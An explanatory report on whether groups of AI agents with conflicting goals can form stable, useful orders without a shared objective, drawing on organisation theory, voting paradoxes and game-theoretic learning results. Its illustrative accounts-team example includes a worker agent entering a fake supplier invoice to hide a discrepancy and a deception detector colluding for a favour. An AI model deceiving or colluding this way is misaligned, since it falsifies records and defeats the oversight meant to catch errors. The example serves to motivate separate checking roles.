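# Whether many AI agents with conflicting goals can form a working society without a shared utility function

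## What the question means and where the comparison with human organisations comes from

A multi-agent system is a group of AI systems that can affect what each other does or knows. Companies now build such groups out of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and give the members office titles such as manager, planner and reviewer. The titles suggest a comparison with human organisations. A firm, a hospital or a ministry works even though the people in it want different things, partly because some do the job, some supervise, some look for faults and some look for lies. It is an open question whether AI agents with conflicting goals could do the same without a single objective that the whole group maximises, and the answer depends a good deal on what the question's terms mean.

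An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools (such as a file system or a payment interface), observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. One model can run as many agents at once, each with its own task and its own record of events so far. Saying that an agent "has a goal" means that its behaviour tends to bring about a certain result, and does not imply that it has feelings.

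### One objective, an apparent one, or none

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose three agents in one company share a single overnight slot on a server, and three jobs are waiting. Their utility functions might look like this:

| | Pay suppliers | Chase unpaid invoices | Prepare tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
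| Sales agent | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tax agent | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A global utility function is a single utility function that the whole population maximises. Management could impose one here, such as the cash that each job brings in or saves by Friday. The three agents' goals would then no longer conflict, and the agents could disagree only about facts, such as how much an unpaid invoice is likely to yield.

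A group can also behave as if it had a shared utility function when nobody wrote one. If the agents bargain every evening and always choose chasing invoices over paying suppliers, and either of those over the tax return, an observer could assign the three jobs values of 3, 2 and 1 and predict every choice the group makes, even though no agent holds those numbers. If the group also controlled all the important decisions, it would be a singleton, the usual term for a single agent, or a coalition acting as one, that has such control.

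Sometimes no shared utility function can represent a group's preferences. For example, purchasing, sales and tax agents might rank three jobs by majority vote on each pair. The purchasing and tax agents prefer paying suppliers to chasing invoices, the purchasing and sales agents prefer chasing invoices to doing the tax return, and the sales and tax agents prefer doing the tax return to paying suppliers. The group's preferences then run in a circle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, and no numbers can satisfy u(pay) > u(chase) > u(tax) > u(pay). Adding up the agents' own scores doesn't rank the jobs either, because if each agent gives 3 to its first choice, 2 to its second and 1 to its third, every job totals 6.

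The server still runs something each night. If the first vote is between paying suppliers and chasing, and the winner is then put against the tax return, the tax return wins. If the first vote is instead between chasing and the tax return, paying suppliers wins the second. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result. A population without a global utility function can be orderly, but its rules of procedure help settle questions that the shared objective would otherwise settle.

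People tend to resist the idea that a pattern can form without a planner. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) recalled that architecture students didn't believe him when he described medieval cities as well-patterned systems that had mostly grown out of many separate decisions.

### Stable, and functional for someone

A stable order is a pattern of behaviour that persists and recovers after small disturbances. If one of the three agents crashes and the voting resumes as before the next evening, the order is stable in that respect. A stable order is functional if it gets some job done, but calling it functional means little without specifying the job and whom it is done for.

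A criminal gang is the standard difficult case for defining a working society. It survives the arrest of a member or two, punishes those who break its rules, and reliably collects protection money. It is stable, and it functions for its members, though not for the shopkeepers who pay. Stability and function alone don't distinguish the gang from the police force that pursues it, so an experiment in which AI agents "form a working society" shows very little until we know who benefits.

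An equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. It can be useless to everybody, as when a payments agent waits for the ledger agent's confirmation while the ledger agent waits for the payment.

This report discusses two kinds of order, conventions and institutions. A convention is a shared choice that each agent follows because the others do, such as writing the day before the month in every ledger entry. It needs no enforcement, because an agent that departs from it only makes trouble for itself. An institution is a lasting set of rules with some means of enforcing them, such as a payment system that blocks any large transfer until two agents have approved it. Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. Developers mostly assess it one system at a time, which does not address the gang problem, because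 agents that are each obedient can still form a gang.

### Four roles and one set of accounts

An AI organisation is a group of AI agents with assigned roles that communicate and work on a common task. For example, the task could be preparing the monthly accounts of a company with several hundred supplier invoices to record.

The worker agent carries out the task. It reads each invoice, matches it to an order and enters it in the ledger. The supervisor splits the work, assigns it and accepts or rejects the result. It gives one worker the transport invoices and another the rent, and sends back a batch with missing dates. The problem detector looks for errors and harms that nobody is hiding. It compares the ledger with the bank statement and finds that one invoice for 4,200 euros was entered twice.

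The deception detector checks whether other agents are misleading. Suppose a ledger and a bank statement disagree by 4,200 euros, and a worker instructed to make them agree enters an invoice from a supplier that does not exist. The totals now match, so the problem detector compares them and finds no discrepancy. If the worker had made an honest mistake, a checker could ask what happened and use the answer, but when the worker is lying, the answer also needs checking. The deception detector therefore has to get evidence that the worker did not produce, from the supplier's registration or directly from the bank.

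One agent could in principle fill all these roles, but human firms separate them because people are bad at finding their own mistakes and have no interest in reporting their own frauds. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed giving AI systems separate roles in which they check one another, for similar reasons. Separation creates a risk of collusion, in which agents cooperate against the purpose of separating them. A deception detector that approves the false invoice in return for a favour has colluded, even though the organisation chart still shows four separate roles.

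### Organisations as a remedy for limited minds

The theory behind the comparison predates AI agents. *Organizations* (1958), by the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, has a chapter on "cognitive limits on rationality" that covers the division of work and communication, next to a chapter on conflict. The book starts from the premise that individuals cannot be as rational as textbook economics assumes.

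Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists what the textbook model of rational choice requires. Decision makers must know all the alternatives, know or compute the consequences of each, evaluate them with certainty, and compare them all on one consistent scale of utility. Real decision makers meet none of these requirements, and so have no general and consistent utility function. Instead, they accept a satisfactory option rather than search for the best, replace vague goals with subgoals whose achievement they can measure, and divide a decision among specialists whose work is coordinated through communication and authority. Simon argued that large organisations can be understood only as a means of coping with these limits.

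He had met the problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, and neither seemed to be seeking more power. Yet they fought continually over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved for either activity. The public works official saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation official saw it as a place where children play with adult help. The case suggests that AI agents may disagree even when they share an objective. When an objective is too vague to act on, each agent has to translate it into a more concrete goal, and those goals can conflict.

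Simon pointed out that maximising requires a common utility function to measure all alternatives, and that his alternative, which he called satisficing, does not. A company may require its accounts within five working days, with fewer than one wrong entry in a thousand, and below a certain cost. Any plan that meets all three requirements is acceptable, so nobody has to say how many errors a day's delay is worth. If no plan meets them, the search continues and the standards gradually fall. A group can work the same way, with each department guarding its own threshold. But if the thresholds cannot all be met at once, some department must give way, and satisficing alone does not determine which.

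The same holds for the firm as a whole. In the theory that Simon took over from the telephone executive Chester Barnard, an organisation survives as long as it offers employees, investors, customers and suppliers enough to keep them all willing to take part. It must make a profit but need not maximise it, and bargaining determines how the surplus is divided. On this account, ordinary companies already work without a global utility function.

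Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, complained that economists who used contracts and self-interest to explain what holds firms together had left out authority, identification and coordination. Identification, the habit of taking the organisation's aims as one's own, is the part of his theory that is hardest to apply to machines. He thought firms could leave decisions to people far from the centre largely because employees have this habit.

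By then, others had applied the theory to computers. In *An Organizational View of Distributed Systems*, the computer scientist Mark Fox (1981) compared programs spread over several machines to human organisations, and found that the way such a system is divided should depend on the complexity of the task, uncertainty and scarce resources. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, went further in *The Society of Mind* (1986) and described the mind itself as a society of small processes, each too simple to count as intelligent. He called these processes agents, though they were far simpler than today's AI agents.

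Minsky's running example is a child who builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on the agents Begin, Add and End. Add gives orders to Find, Put and Get, and so on down to the agents that move the fingers. In the book's section *Hierarchies*, he compared Builder to a high-level executive and listed the decisions that go into designing any society, "human or mechanical": which agents choose which others to do what jobs, who decides which jobs get done at all, who decides how much effort to spend, and how to settle conflicts. The supervisor in the accounts example can make most of these decisions, but it has no obvious way to settle a conflict between itself and a detector.

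Minsky himself warned that because mental agents are so limited, "we should not try to extend very far the analogy" with human supervisors and workers. Builder does not choose its subordinates, because their jobs are already arranged. It does not plan, and it has no means of dealing with accidents. He added that the roles are relative, since Add is a subordinate to Builder and a boss to Find.

Minsky's warning still holds for AI agents, but no longer for the reason he gave. An agent built on a language model can plan, pick its subordinates and improvise when a file is missing, so it is much closer to a human supervisor than Builder was. Minsky's list also leaves out lying, understandably, since parts like Find and Grasp are too simple to deceive one another.

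### Where AI agents differ from employees

Reid and colleagues distinguish the practices of human organisations that carry over to AI agents from those that break. Many carry over, including giving each role only the permissions it needs, separating the power to start a payment from the power to approve it, keeping audit trails, and vetting suppliers before dealing with them. Problems start with rules that rest on an unstated assumption that a human will follow them.

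A company can start any number of agents from one specification, and a flaw in the specification then appears in all of them at once. A human workforce has no equivalent, because people make different mistakes. This matters for the four roles because if the worker and the problem detector run on the same model, both may misread the same invoice in the same way, and the second signature adds little to the first. Agents also work much faster than people, so a wrong exchange rate can pass through thousands of entries before anyone opens the first alert, and a review system designed for human pace develops a backlog.

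Agents' identities are also short-lived. An agent may exist only for the length of one task and leave nothing behind that could earn or lose a reputation. In a firm, dismissal removes the bad employee and warns the others. Richard Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, recommended controlling learning machines much as one controls junior bureaucrats, by probation, supervision, audit and removal. Removal can still work if the company withdraws the faulty specification and does not merely shut down one copy, but the threat of it does not deter agents. Reid and colleagues regard deterrents such as dismissal and liability as inapplicable to agents.

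However, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that a penalty can work without fear or pain. An agent that behaves in complex ways to bring about some outcome may also change course when a penalty would put that outcome out of reach. Even on this more hopeful view, a penalty works only if the agent lasts long enough to receive it and someone can identify that agent.

Employment has only a partial counterpart among AI agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare firms with agent systems in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. They trace an employee's incentives to a contract and a balance of risk and reward, and an agent's to a reward function that somebody specified. They also treat the user or provider as the source of the agent's goals, a role that management has in a firm. Simon explained the employment contract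 by the fact that a secretary has no great preference for typing one letter over another, so the employer can decide later. By that measure, an agent trained to follow instructions looks like an ideal employee. But loyalty also guides people in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is much less clear what would guide an agent in those situations.

Canhui Liu (2026) argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that an agent's role comes from the surrounding text and software. A reviewer agent reviews because its prompt, permissions and validation rules call for it, not because it belongs to a profession with standards. Liu calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue" because they divide work, coordinate, repeat routines, pass material across boundaries and produce joint results, but without motivation, trust or employment. Liu tested seven forms of agent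 organisation on 8,000 simulated tasks and added traces from runs with real language models. Forms that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handovers that lost information, discussion among agents prone to the same errors, or extra checking. Forms that used a durable shared record that every agent could inspect did better. Most of the tasks were synthetic, so the results are better evidence of the mechanism than of how large the effect would be in real offices. Liu also claims that agents do not form informal coalitions, which is hard to reconcile with the incidents of 2026 in which agents organised themselves without being asked.

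### When a population counts as a society

An accounts team of four agents is an AI organisation, but it must meet further requirements to count as a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives four such requirements.

The members must have individualised objectives, so that each can pursue its own aim even against the other agents or the system as a whole. These aims may be identical, as when every trader in a market seeks its own profit. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that together write software do not qualify, because they exist only for the common product. There must also be rules and governance, which excludes independent agents that meet by chance on the open internet. The agents must be autonomous, so high-speed trading programs that carry out fixed strategies form, at most, a society of the firms that run them. The population must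 be large and complex, which excludes two or three agents haggling over a price, as well as commercial chatbots that serve billions of people but have no lasting relations with one another.

Lee and colleagues judge that no AI agent society yet meets this standard. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has enough agents, but its public record does not show how much they decide for themselves and how much their users steer them. Businesses are even further from meeting the standard. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding tools that start several workers under one coordinator.

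The first requirement matters for the four roles. If every agent in the accounts team serves the company's single aim, the team has a global objective and avoids the difficult question. That question arises when the deception detector is scored on the lies it exposes, whether or not exposing them suits the supervisor. The detector then has an individualised objective, which makes it useful but also a possible source of conflict.

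The requirement of governance is more debatable. Lee and colleagues require constraints from the platform that hosts the agents. By that definition, a population that kept order by convention alone, without enforcement by a host, would not count as a society, however well it worked. It would be better to find out whether agents need a host's enforcement than to settle the question by definition.

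## When agents with different goals settle into a pattern

Long before anyone built an AI agent, economists and game theorists studied what happens when every member of a group pursues its own utility function and no outside authority steps in. Most of their results depend on what the members want and know, not on whether they are people, so the results apply to AI agents to the extent that the agents meet the assumptions.

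### Votes and Arrow's theorem

The circular majority votes of the purchasing, sales and tax agents can also cost the group money, through what economists call a money pump. Suppose the tax return has tonight's slot, and a contractor offers to replace it with chasing invoices for a fee of one euro. A majority prefers chasing invoices, so the group pays. A majority also prefers paying suppliers to chasing invoices, and the tax return to paying suppliers, so the group pays for two more swaps and ends up with the tax return again, three euros poorer.

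A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two options, no rule for turning the members' rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once. In the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), they are:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that the members might have.
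- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single member's strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Majority voting breaks the condition against cycles, and adding up points breaks the last condition. In the server example, every job had 6 points. Suppose the sales agent, which ranked chasing invoices first, the tax return second and paying suppliers third, swaps its last two. Paying suppliers rises to 7 points, chasing invoices stays at 6 and the tax return falls to 5. Paying suppliers is now ahead of chasing invoices, although no agent changed the order in which it ranked those two jobs. Such a rule can also give agents a reason to misreport their rankings. If the sales agent's true ranking is the new one, it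 can bring chasing invoices back into a tie for first place by reporting the old one.

Some of Arrow's conditions are easier to relax for AI agents than for voters. One is that the rule must handle any rankings. Arrow required this because he assumed that the rule's designer would not know people's tastes in advance, but a company that writes its agents' objectives knows something about them. If all the options lie on one scale, such as the day on which a job runs, and each agent likes options less the further they lie from its favourite, majority votes cannot cycle. They can cycle when options differ in several respects at once, such as day and cost, and a well-chosen series of votes can then usually lead from any option to any other.

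Arrow also used only rankings, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. An AI agent's utilities may be stored as numbers, which makes them easy to add but no easier to compare between agents. If someone multiplies all the sales agent's numbers by ten, the agent will make the same choices, but the group's total will depend mostly on that agent's numbers. Someone has to set the scale for each agent, and that choice determines how much each agent counts.

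A group can also give up a full ranking and require only that its strict preferences be consistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions still hold, the only possible result is an oligarchy, in which some set of members gets whatever they all strictly prefer and each of them can block any change. The oligarchy can range from a single dictator to the whole group, which then makes a change only when nobody objects.

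### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Requiring unanimity stops the money pump. Whatever swap the contractor offers, at least one of the three agents objects, so tonight's job stays as it is and the contractor earns nothing. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such a committee can be safe from exploitation without having a utility function.

His example was a committee choosing pizza toppings, but the server example also works. We can consider only the purchasing and sales agents and add the option of paying suppliers early at a discount, which both agents prefer to an ordinary payment run.

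| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Discounted payment | Ordinary payment | Chase invoices |
| Sales agent | Chase invoices | Discounted payment | Ordinary payment |

The committee will swap an ordinary payment for a discounted one, but it will not swap either kind of payment for chasing invoices, or chasing invoices for either kind of payment. If refusing to swap in both directions meant that two options were equally good, chasing invoices would be as good as each kind of payment. The two kinds of payment would then be equally good, but the committee prefers the discounted one, so no utility function fits its choices.

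Wentworth argued more generally that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. The committee needs one member for each ranking in the smallest set of rankings that reproduces those preferences, meaning that one option is preferred to another exactly when it ranks higher in all of them.

Traders in a market exchange goods only when neither side loses, and they never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. The distribution of wealth therefore depends on past trades in a way that current prices don't show. Two markets with the same prices today may buy different things tomorrow because different traders got rich in the past. An observer who sees only the prices cannot find a utility function that explains both markets' choices.

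Four years later, Wentworth (2023) withdrew part of the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, because a veto committee misses changes that would benefit all its members. Suppose outsiders offer the purchasing and sales agents random swaps over many nights. Both agents would gain from fewer nights of ordinary payments and more of discounted ones, but the committee often gets stuck because the purchasing agent blocks the step from ordinary payments to chasing invoices, and the sales agent blocks the step from chasing invoices to discounted payments.

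The purchasing and sales agents can fix this with a contract in which each promises to let its step through with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that the expected number of nights spent chasing invoices doesn't change. The only net effect is that some ordinary payments become discounted ones, which both agents prefer. They can keep making contracts of this kind until no gaps like this remain in the committee's preferences. A single utility function then describes the committee.

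The argument is informal, and it works only if the agents can make binding commitments, roughly agree on which offers are likely to come, and bargain over the many possible contracts without the talks breaking down. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes between a group that nobody can drain of money through a series of trades and a group that never passes up a guaranteed gain. The speaker who represents Wentworth expects many real systems to have the first property and few to have the second. That seems right for human committees, which find contracts slow and expensive to write, but it is less obvious for software agents, which might write them cheaply and end up merging their goals.

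### Climbing a function that nobody chose

Most groups don't vote on everything. Each agent acts, sees what the others do and adjusts. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the precise version of the equilibrium defined earlier. Write a_i for agent i's action, a_-i for everyone else's, and u_i for agent i's utility function. The actions a* are a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative b,

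u_i(a*_i, a*_-i) ≥ u_i(b, a*_-i).

Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, if players may choose between actions at random. An equilibrium in which nobody randomises is called pure. His proof does not show how players would reach an equilibrium, but in one class of games the answer is simple.

Suppose ten agents each have a file to send every hour, and each cares only about its own delay. A slow line always takes 10 minutes. A fast line takes one minute for each agent using it, so four agents wait four minutes each. If a fifth agent switches from the slow line to join them, its delay falls from 10 minutes to 5.

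Now define a number Φ for the whole group. Count 10 for each agent on the slow line, count 1 + 2 + ... + k for the k agents on the fast line, add everything up and put a minus sign in front. With four agents on the fast line, Φ is −70, and with five it is −65. It has risen by 5, exactly the number of minutes that the switching agent saved. The same holds for every possible switch. A game is a potential game if it has a function Φ such that, for every agent i and all actions a and b,

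u_i(b, a_-i) − u_i(a, a_-i) = Φ(b, a_-i) − Φ(a, a_-i).

Selfish agents must therefore settle into a pattern if they move one at a time and only when they gain. Each move raises Φ, and there are only finitely many arrangements, so the moves must eventually stop. The result is a pure Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by moving alone. In the example, this happens with nine or ten agents on the fast line.

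The ten agents know nothing of Φ, and no designer wrote it down, but their moves raise it. Φ is therefore close to a global utility function. The main difference is that the agents stop wherever no single move would raise Φ, even if Φ is higher elsewhere.

Potential games are rare when all games are counted equally. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, considered every game in which no player is ever indifferent between two of its own actions. Among those with a pure equilibrium, the share that are potential games shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of players grows. But real situations are not drawn at random from all games, and sharing a line or a server often produces a potential game. The result is therefore a stronger objection to using potential games as a general theory than to using them as a design tool.

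More encouragingly, Johnston and colleagues also found that in nearly all games with a pure equilibrium, players who follow a simple rule eventually reach one and stay there. In each round, each player either repeats its last action or switches to its best reply to what the others just did, with fixed probabilities. The share of games that are exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. However, the theorem requires many players with few actions each, and a handful of agents that can write any text is close to the opposite case. The paper also leaves open how long the process takes.

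### What learners are sure to reach

An agent may not even know that it is in a game. It can still keep a record of what happened and ask how much better it would have done with one fixed action throughout. The average shortfall is its regret. Over T rounds,

Regret_i(T) = max over b of (1/T) Σ_t [u_i(b, a_-i at round t) − u_i(a at round t)].

Several learning methods drive an agent's average regret to zero whatever the other agents do. In one family, called "follow the regularised leader", the agent shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned most so far, while a penalty term stops it from jumping to a single action. In the ordinary round-by-round setting, its average regret after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T.

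If every agent in a group learns this way, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no agent would expect to gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because when the record of play is treated as the distribution, this condition is the same as every agent having zero regret. The guarantee suits agents with conflicting goals well because no agent needs to know what the others want.

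This guarantee is also rather weak. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, point out that the set of coarse correlated equilibria is large and can include absurd behaviour. In some games, there is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which agents choose only actions that are worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. The guarantee also covers only averages over time, not what the agents do on any particular day.

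In the accounts team, for example, the deception detector has time each day to check either the transport ledger or the rent ledger, and a dishonest worker hides a false invoice in one of them. The detector wins if it checks the ledger with the false invoice, and otherwise the worker wins. Game theorists call this matching pennies, and its only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. If the worker starts out favouring transport, the detector learns to check transport, the worker moves to rent, the detector follows, and the worker goes back to transport.

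Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that regularised learners in such games keep cycling. In a continuous-time version of the learning rule, a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, and almost every path returns again and again to near its starting point. The result holds even if the two agents use different penalty terms, and it extends to networks of agents that compete in pairs. A company's monthly report may therefore show the detector dividing its time evenly even though, on most days, it checks one ledger far more than the other.

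A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments depend on its own utility function and on everyone's current behaviour, but not on the other agents' utility functions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth uncoupled rule, however clever, leads to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one.

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses three agents in a ring, each with two actions and each wanting to act differently from the next agent. In the only equilibrium, all three choose between their actions at random with equal probability. Suppose an uncoupled rule, in which no agent's adjustment depends on the others' payoffs, always led play to a game's equilibrium. If agent 1 shifts to choosing one action 51 per cent of the time, a small change to agent 3's payoffs alone can make this new position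 the equilibrium. In the changed game, the rule must leave agent 1 where it is. Because agent 1's adjustment cannot depend on agent 3's payoffs, agent 1 must also stay there in the original game. The same reasoning applies to agents 2 and 3. No agent corrects its own deviation, so the equilibrium cannot attract all the play that starts near it.

There are ways around the theorem. Some uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in special families of games, including potential games and two-player zero-sum games, although the regularised learners above do not in the zero-sum case. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which the agents' actions depend on one another. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that agents that experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can find a pure equilibrium wherever one exists. The theorem also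 does not apply to agents that can read each other's objectives, since they are not uncoupled. A company could let its own agents do this, but could hardly arrange it for its competitors' agents.

Later work examined whether the barrier remains when agents know everything. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games no continuous rule, uncoupled or not, converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, narrowed this result considerably. The 2022 proof relies on a game with numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, it is easy to describe a rule that converges by choosing an equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But working out the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium, for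 which nobody knows a fast general method.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule can be both quick to compute at each step and guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game. They proved this for two families of rules, but the general case is open. If they are right, more capable agents will not overcome this limit by thinking harder at each step. When a large population of AI agents does reach an equilibrium, it is probably because of the game's special structure or something the agents use to coordinate.

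### Prices that never settle

Prices are the most familiar device of that kind, and the economist Friedrich Hayek valued them for conveying knowledge that no planner could collect. In the textbook account, the price of a good rises when people want more of it than there is and falls when they want less, until every market clears. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, constructed a small economy in which prices adjust this way but the markets never all clear.

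It has three traders and three goods. The first trader owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. With prices p1, p2 and p3, the first trader has an income of p1 and buys p1/(p1 + p2) of each good it wants. The demand for good 1 beyond the supply is then

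p3/(p3 + p1) − p2/(p1 + p2),

and the other two goods follow the same pattern. The only equilibrium has all three prices equal.

Scarf showed that if each price changes at a rate equal to this excess demand, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. If the squares add up to 3, all three equilibrium prices are 1, and their product is 1. Every other set of prices with the same sum of squares has a smaller product. An economy that starts at any of these other prices keeps its smaller product, so it circles the equilibrium and never reaches it.

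Scarf gave further examples with less extreme preferences and thought that instability was fairly common. Prices do converge if all goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one raises demand for every other. Computing resources may often not be substitutes. An agent running a job that needs processor time and memory in a fixed ratio has much the same preferences as Scarf's traders, so prices in a market for both could plausibly cycle too.

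People's behaviour fits the theory surprisingly well. Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, had people trade in a laboratory version of Scarf's economy, making bids and offers to each other with no auctioneer to adjust prices. Average prices still converged or circled as the model predicted, and when they circled, they moved in the predicted direction. Goeree and Lindsay, in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, repeated the experiment and saw the same instability, which wasted gains from trade and distributed the rest unevenly.

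They then changed the market's rules but not the traders' preferences. Each trader submitted a schedule of how much it would buy at every price, and a computer calculated prices that would clear all the markets together. Prices now converged quickly, and the outcome was more efficient and much more equal. The method works because it uses information about how each price affects demand for the other goods, which ordinary price adjustment ignores. Hart and Mas-Colell mention a similar impossibility result for prices that respond only to their own market. In this case, the traders reached a stable order without a common goal, but they needed a central calculation to do it.

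### Stable and wasteful

Even when a group settles into a pattern, the pattern may be a bad one. In the example with ten agents and two lines, nine or ten agents end up on the fast line, and the table shows the resulting loss.

| Agents on the fast line | Delay on the fast line (minutes) | Total delay (minutes) | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 76 | −70 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | −65 |
| 6 | 6 | 76 | −61 |
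| 9 | 9 | 91 | −55 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | −55 |

Total delay is lowest with five agents on each line. A sixth agent that moves to the fast line saves itself 4 minutes but delays each of the five agents already there by a minute. Φ includes this saving but not the delay to the others, so it keeps rising even though total delay increases.

The example is a small version of one that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. In Pigou's version, many drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the average journey lasts 1 hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾ of an hour. Nobody would be worse off than in equilibrium, but the drivers on the first road would have a reason to switch.

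Computer scientists call the ratio between the cost of the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible cost the price of anarchy. Here it is 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic. The ratio can be much higher when delays rise more steeply. If the second road takes x to the tenth power hours, everyone still uses it, but the best possible average is about 0.28 hours. As the power increases, the ratio grows without limit. It is therefore a bad idea to let self-interested agents decide how much to use a shared resource that works well until it suddenly clogs.

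Bounds of this kind can hold even for agents that never reach an equilibrium. Let C(a) be the total cost of the joint actions a, let C_i be agent i's share, and let a* be the best joint actions. Roughgarden considered games in which two numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, satisfy

Σ_i C_i(a*_i, a_-i) ≤ λ·C(a*) + μ·C(a)

for all joint actions a. The left side is what the agents would pay if each of them, alone, switched to its part in the best plan. An agent with no regret pays on average no more than it would have paid with that fixed action. Adding this up over all the agents, the average of C(a) is at most λ·C(a*) plus μ times the average of C(a), and so at most λ/(1 − μ) times the lowest possible cost. For a finite number of agents choosing among lines whose delay rises in a straight line, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 will do, and the average cost is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

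This may be the most useful result in the theory for a population without a shared objective. Even if the agents have conflicting goals and their behavior cycles forever, the total waste stays within a known limit. The limit depends on the game, though, so someone has to check that the condition holds before relying on that limit.

### Efficient outcomes and weighted sums

An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Putting all ten agents on the fast line is not efficient, because moving five of them to the slow line leaves those five with the same 10 minutes and halves the delay for the rest. A group can reach efficient outcomes without having a common objective, although a well-known mathematical result seems to suggest otherwise.

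Suppose that the agents can randomise between outcomes and that each judges a lottery by its expected utility. Then for every efficient outcome there are weights w_1, ..., w_n, none of them negative and not all zero, such that the outcome maximises

w_1·u_1 + w_2·u_2 + ... + w_n·u_n.

The reason is geometric. Each possible outcome can be plotted as a point, with one coordinate for each agent's utility. Lotteries between outcomes fill in the space between the points, so the possible outcomes form a solid shape without dents, and the efficient ones lie on its outer surface. A plane can touch this surface at any point without cutting into the shape, and the plane's tilt gives the weight on each agent's utility.

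The economist Takashi Negishi applied this idea to markets in 1960. Under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Traders who gain less utility from an extra unit of money have larger weights, so rich traders tend to count for more.

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if the preferences of each individual and of the group as a whole satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions. The theorem assumes that the group has a utility function, which is in doubt for a society of AI agents with conflicting goals.

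The result depends on whether the agents can use lotteries. Suppose two agents cannot randomise and have only three options, which give them utilities of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The option (1, 1) is efficient, since each alternative makes one of the agents worse off. But it never has the highest weighted sum of utilities, because the option preferred by the agent with the larger weight always has a higher one. If the agents can toss a coin between the other two options, each has an expected utility of 1.5, so (1, 1) is no longer efficient. Wentworth's contract between committee members relies on randomisation in a similar way.

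Even where the conditions hold, knowing that the agents maximise some weighted sum of their utilities doesn't help to predict which efficient outcome they will choose. Imagine two agents dividing an hour of server time, each with a utility equal to the square root of its share. Every division that uses the full hour is efficient, and every one maximises the sum for some pair of weights. Equal weights give an equal split, and weights of 2 to 1 give a split of 48 minutes to 12. An observer works out the weights after the agents have chosen, and the weights may reflect only who bargained better.

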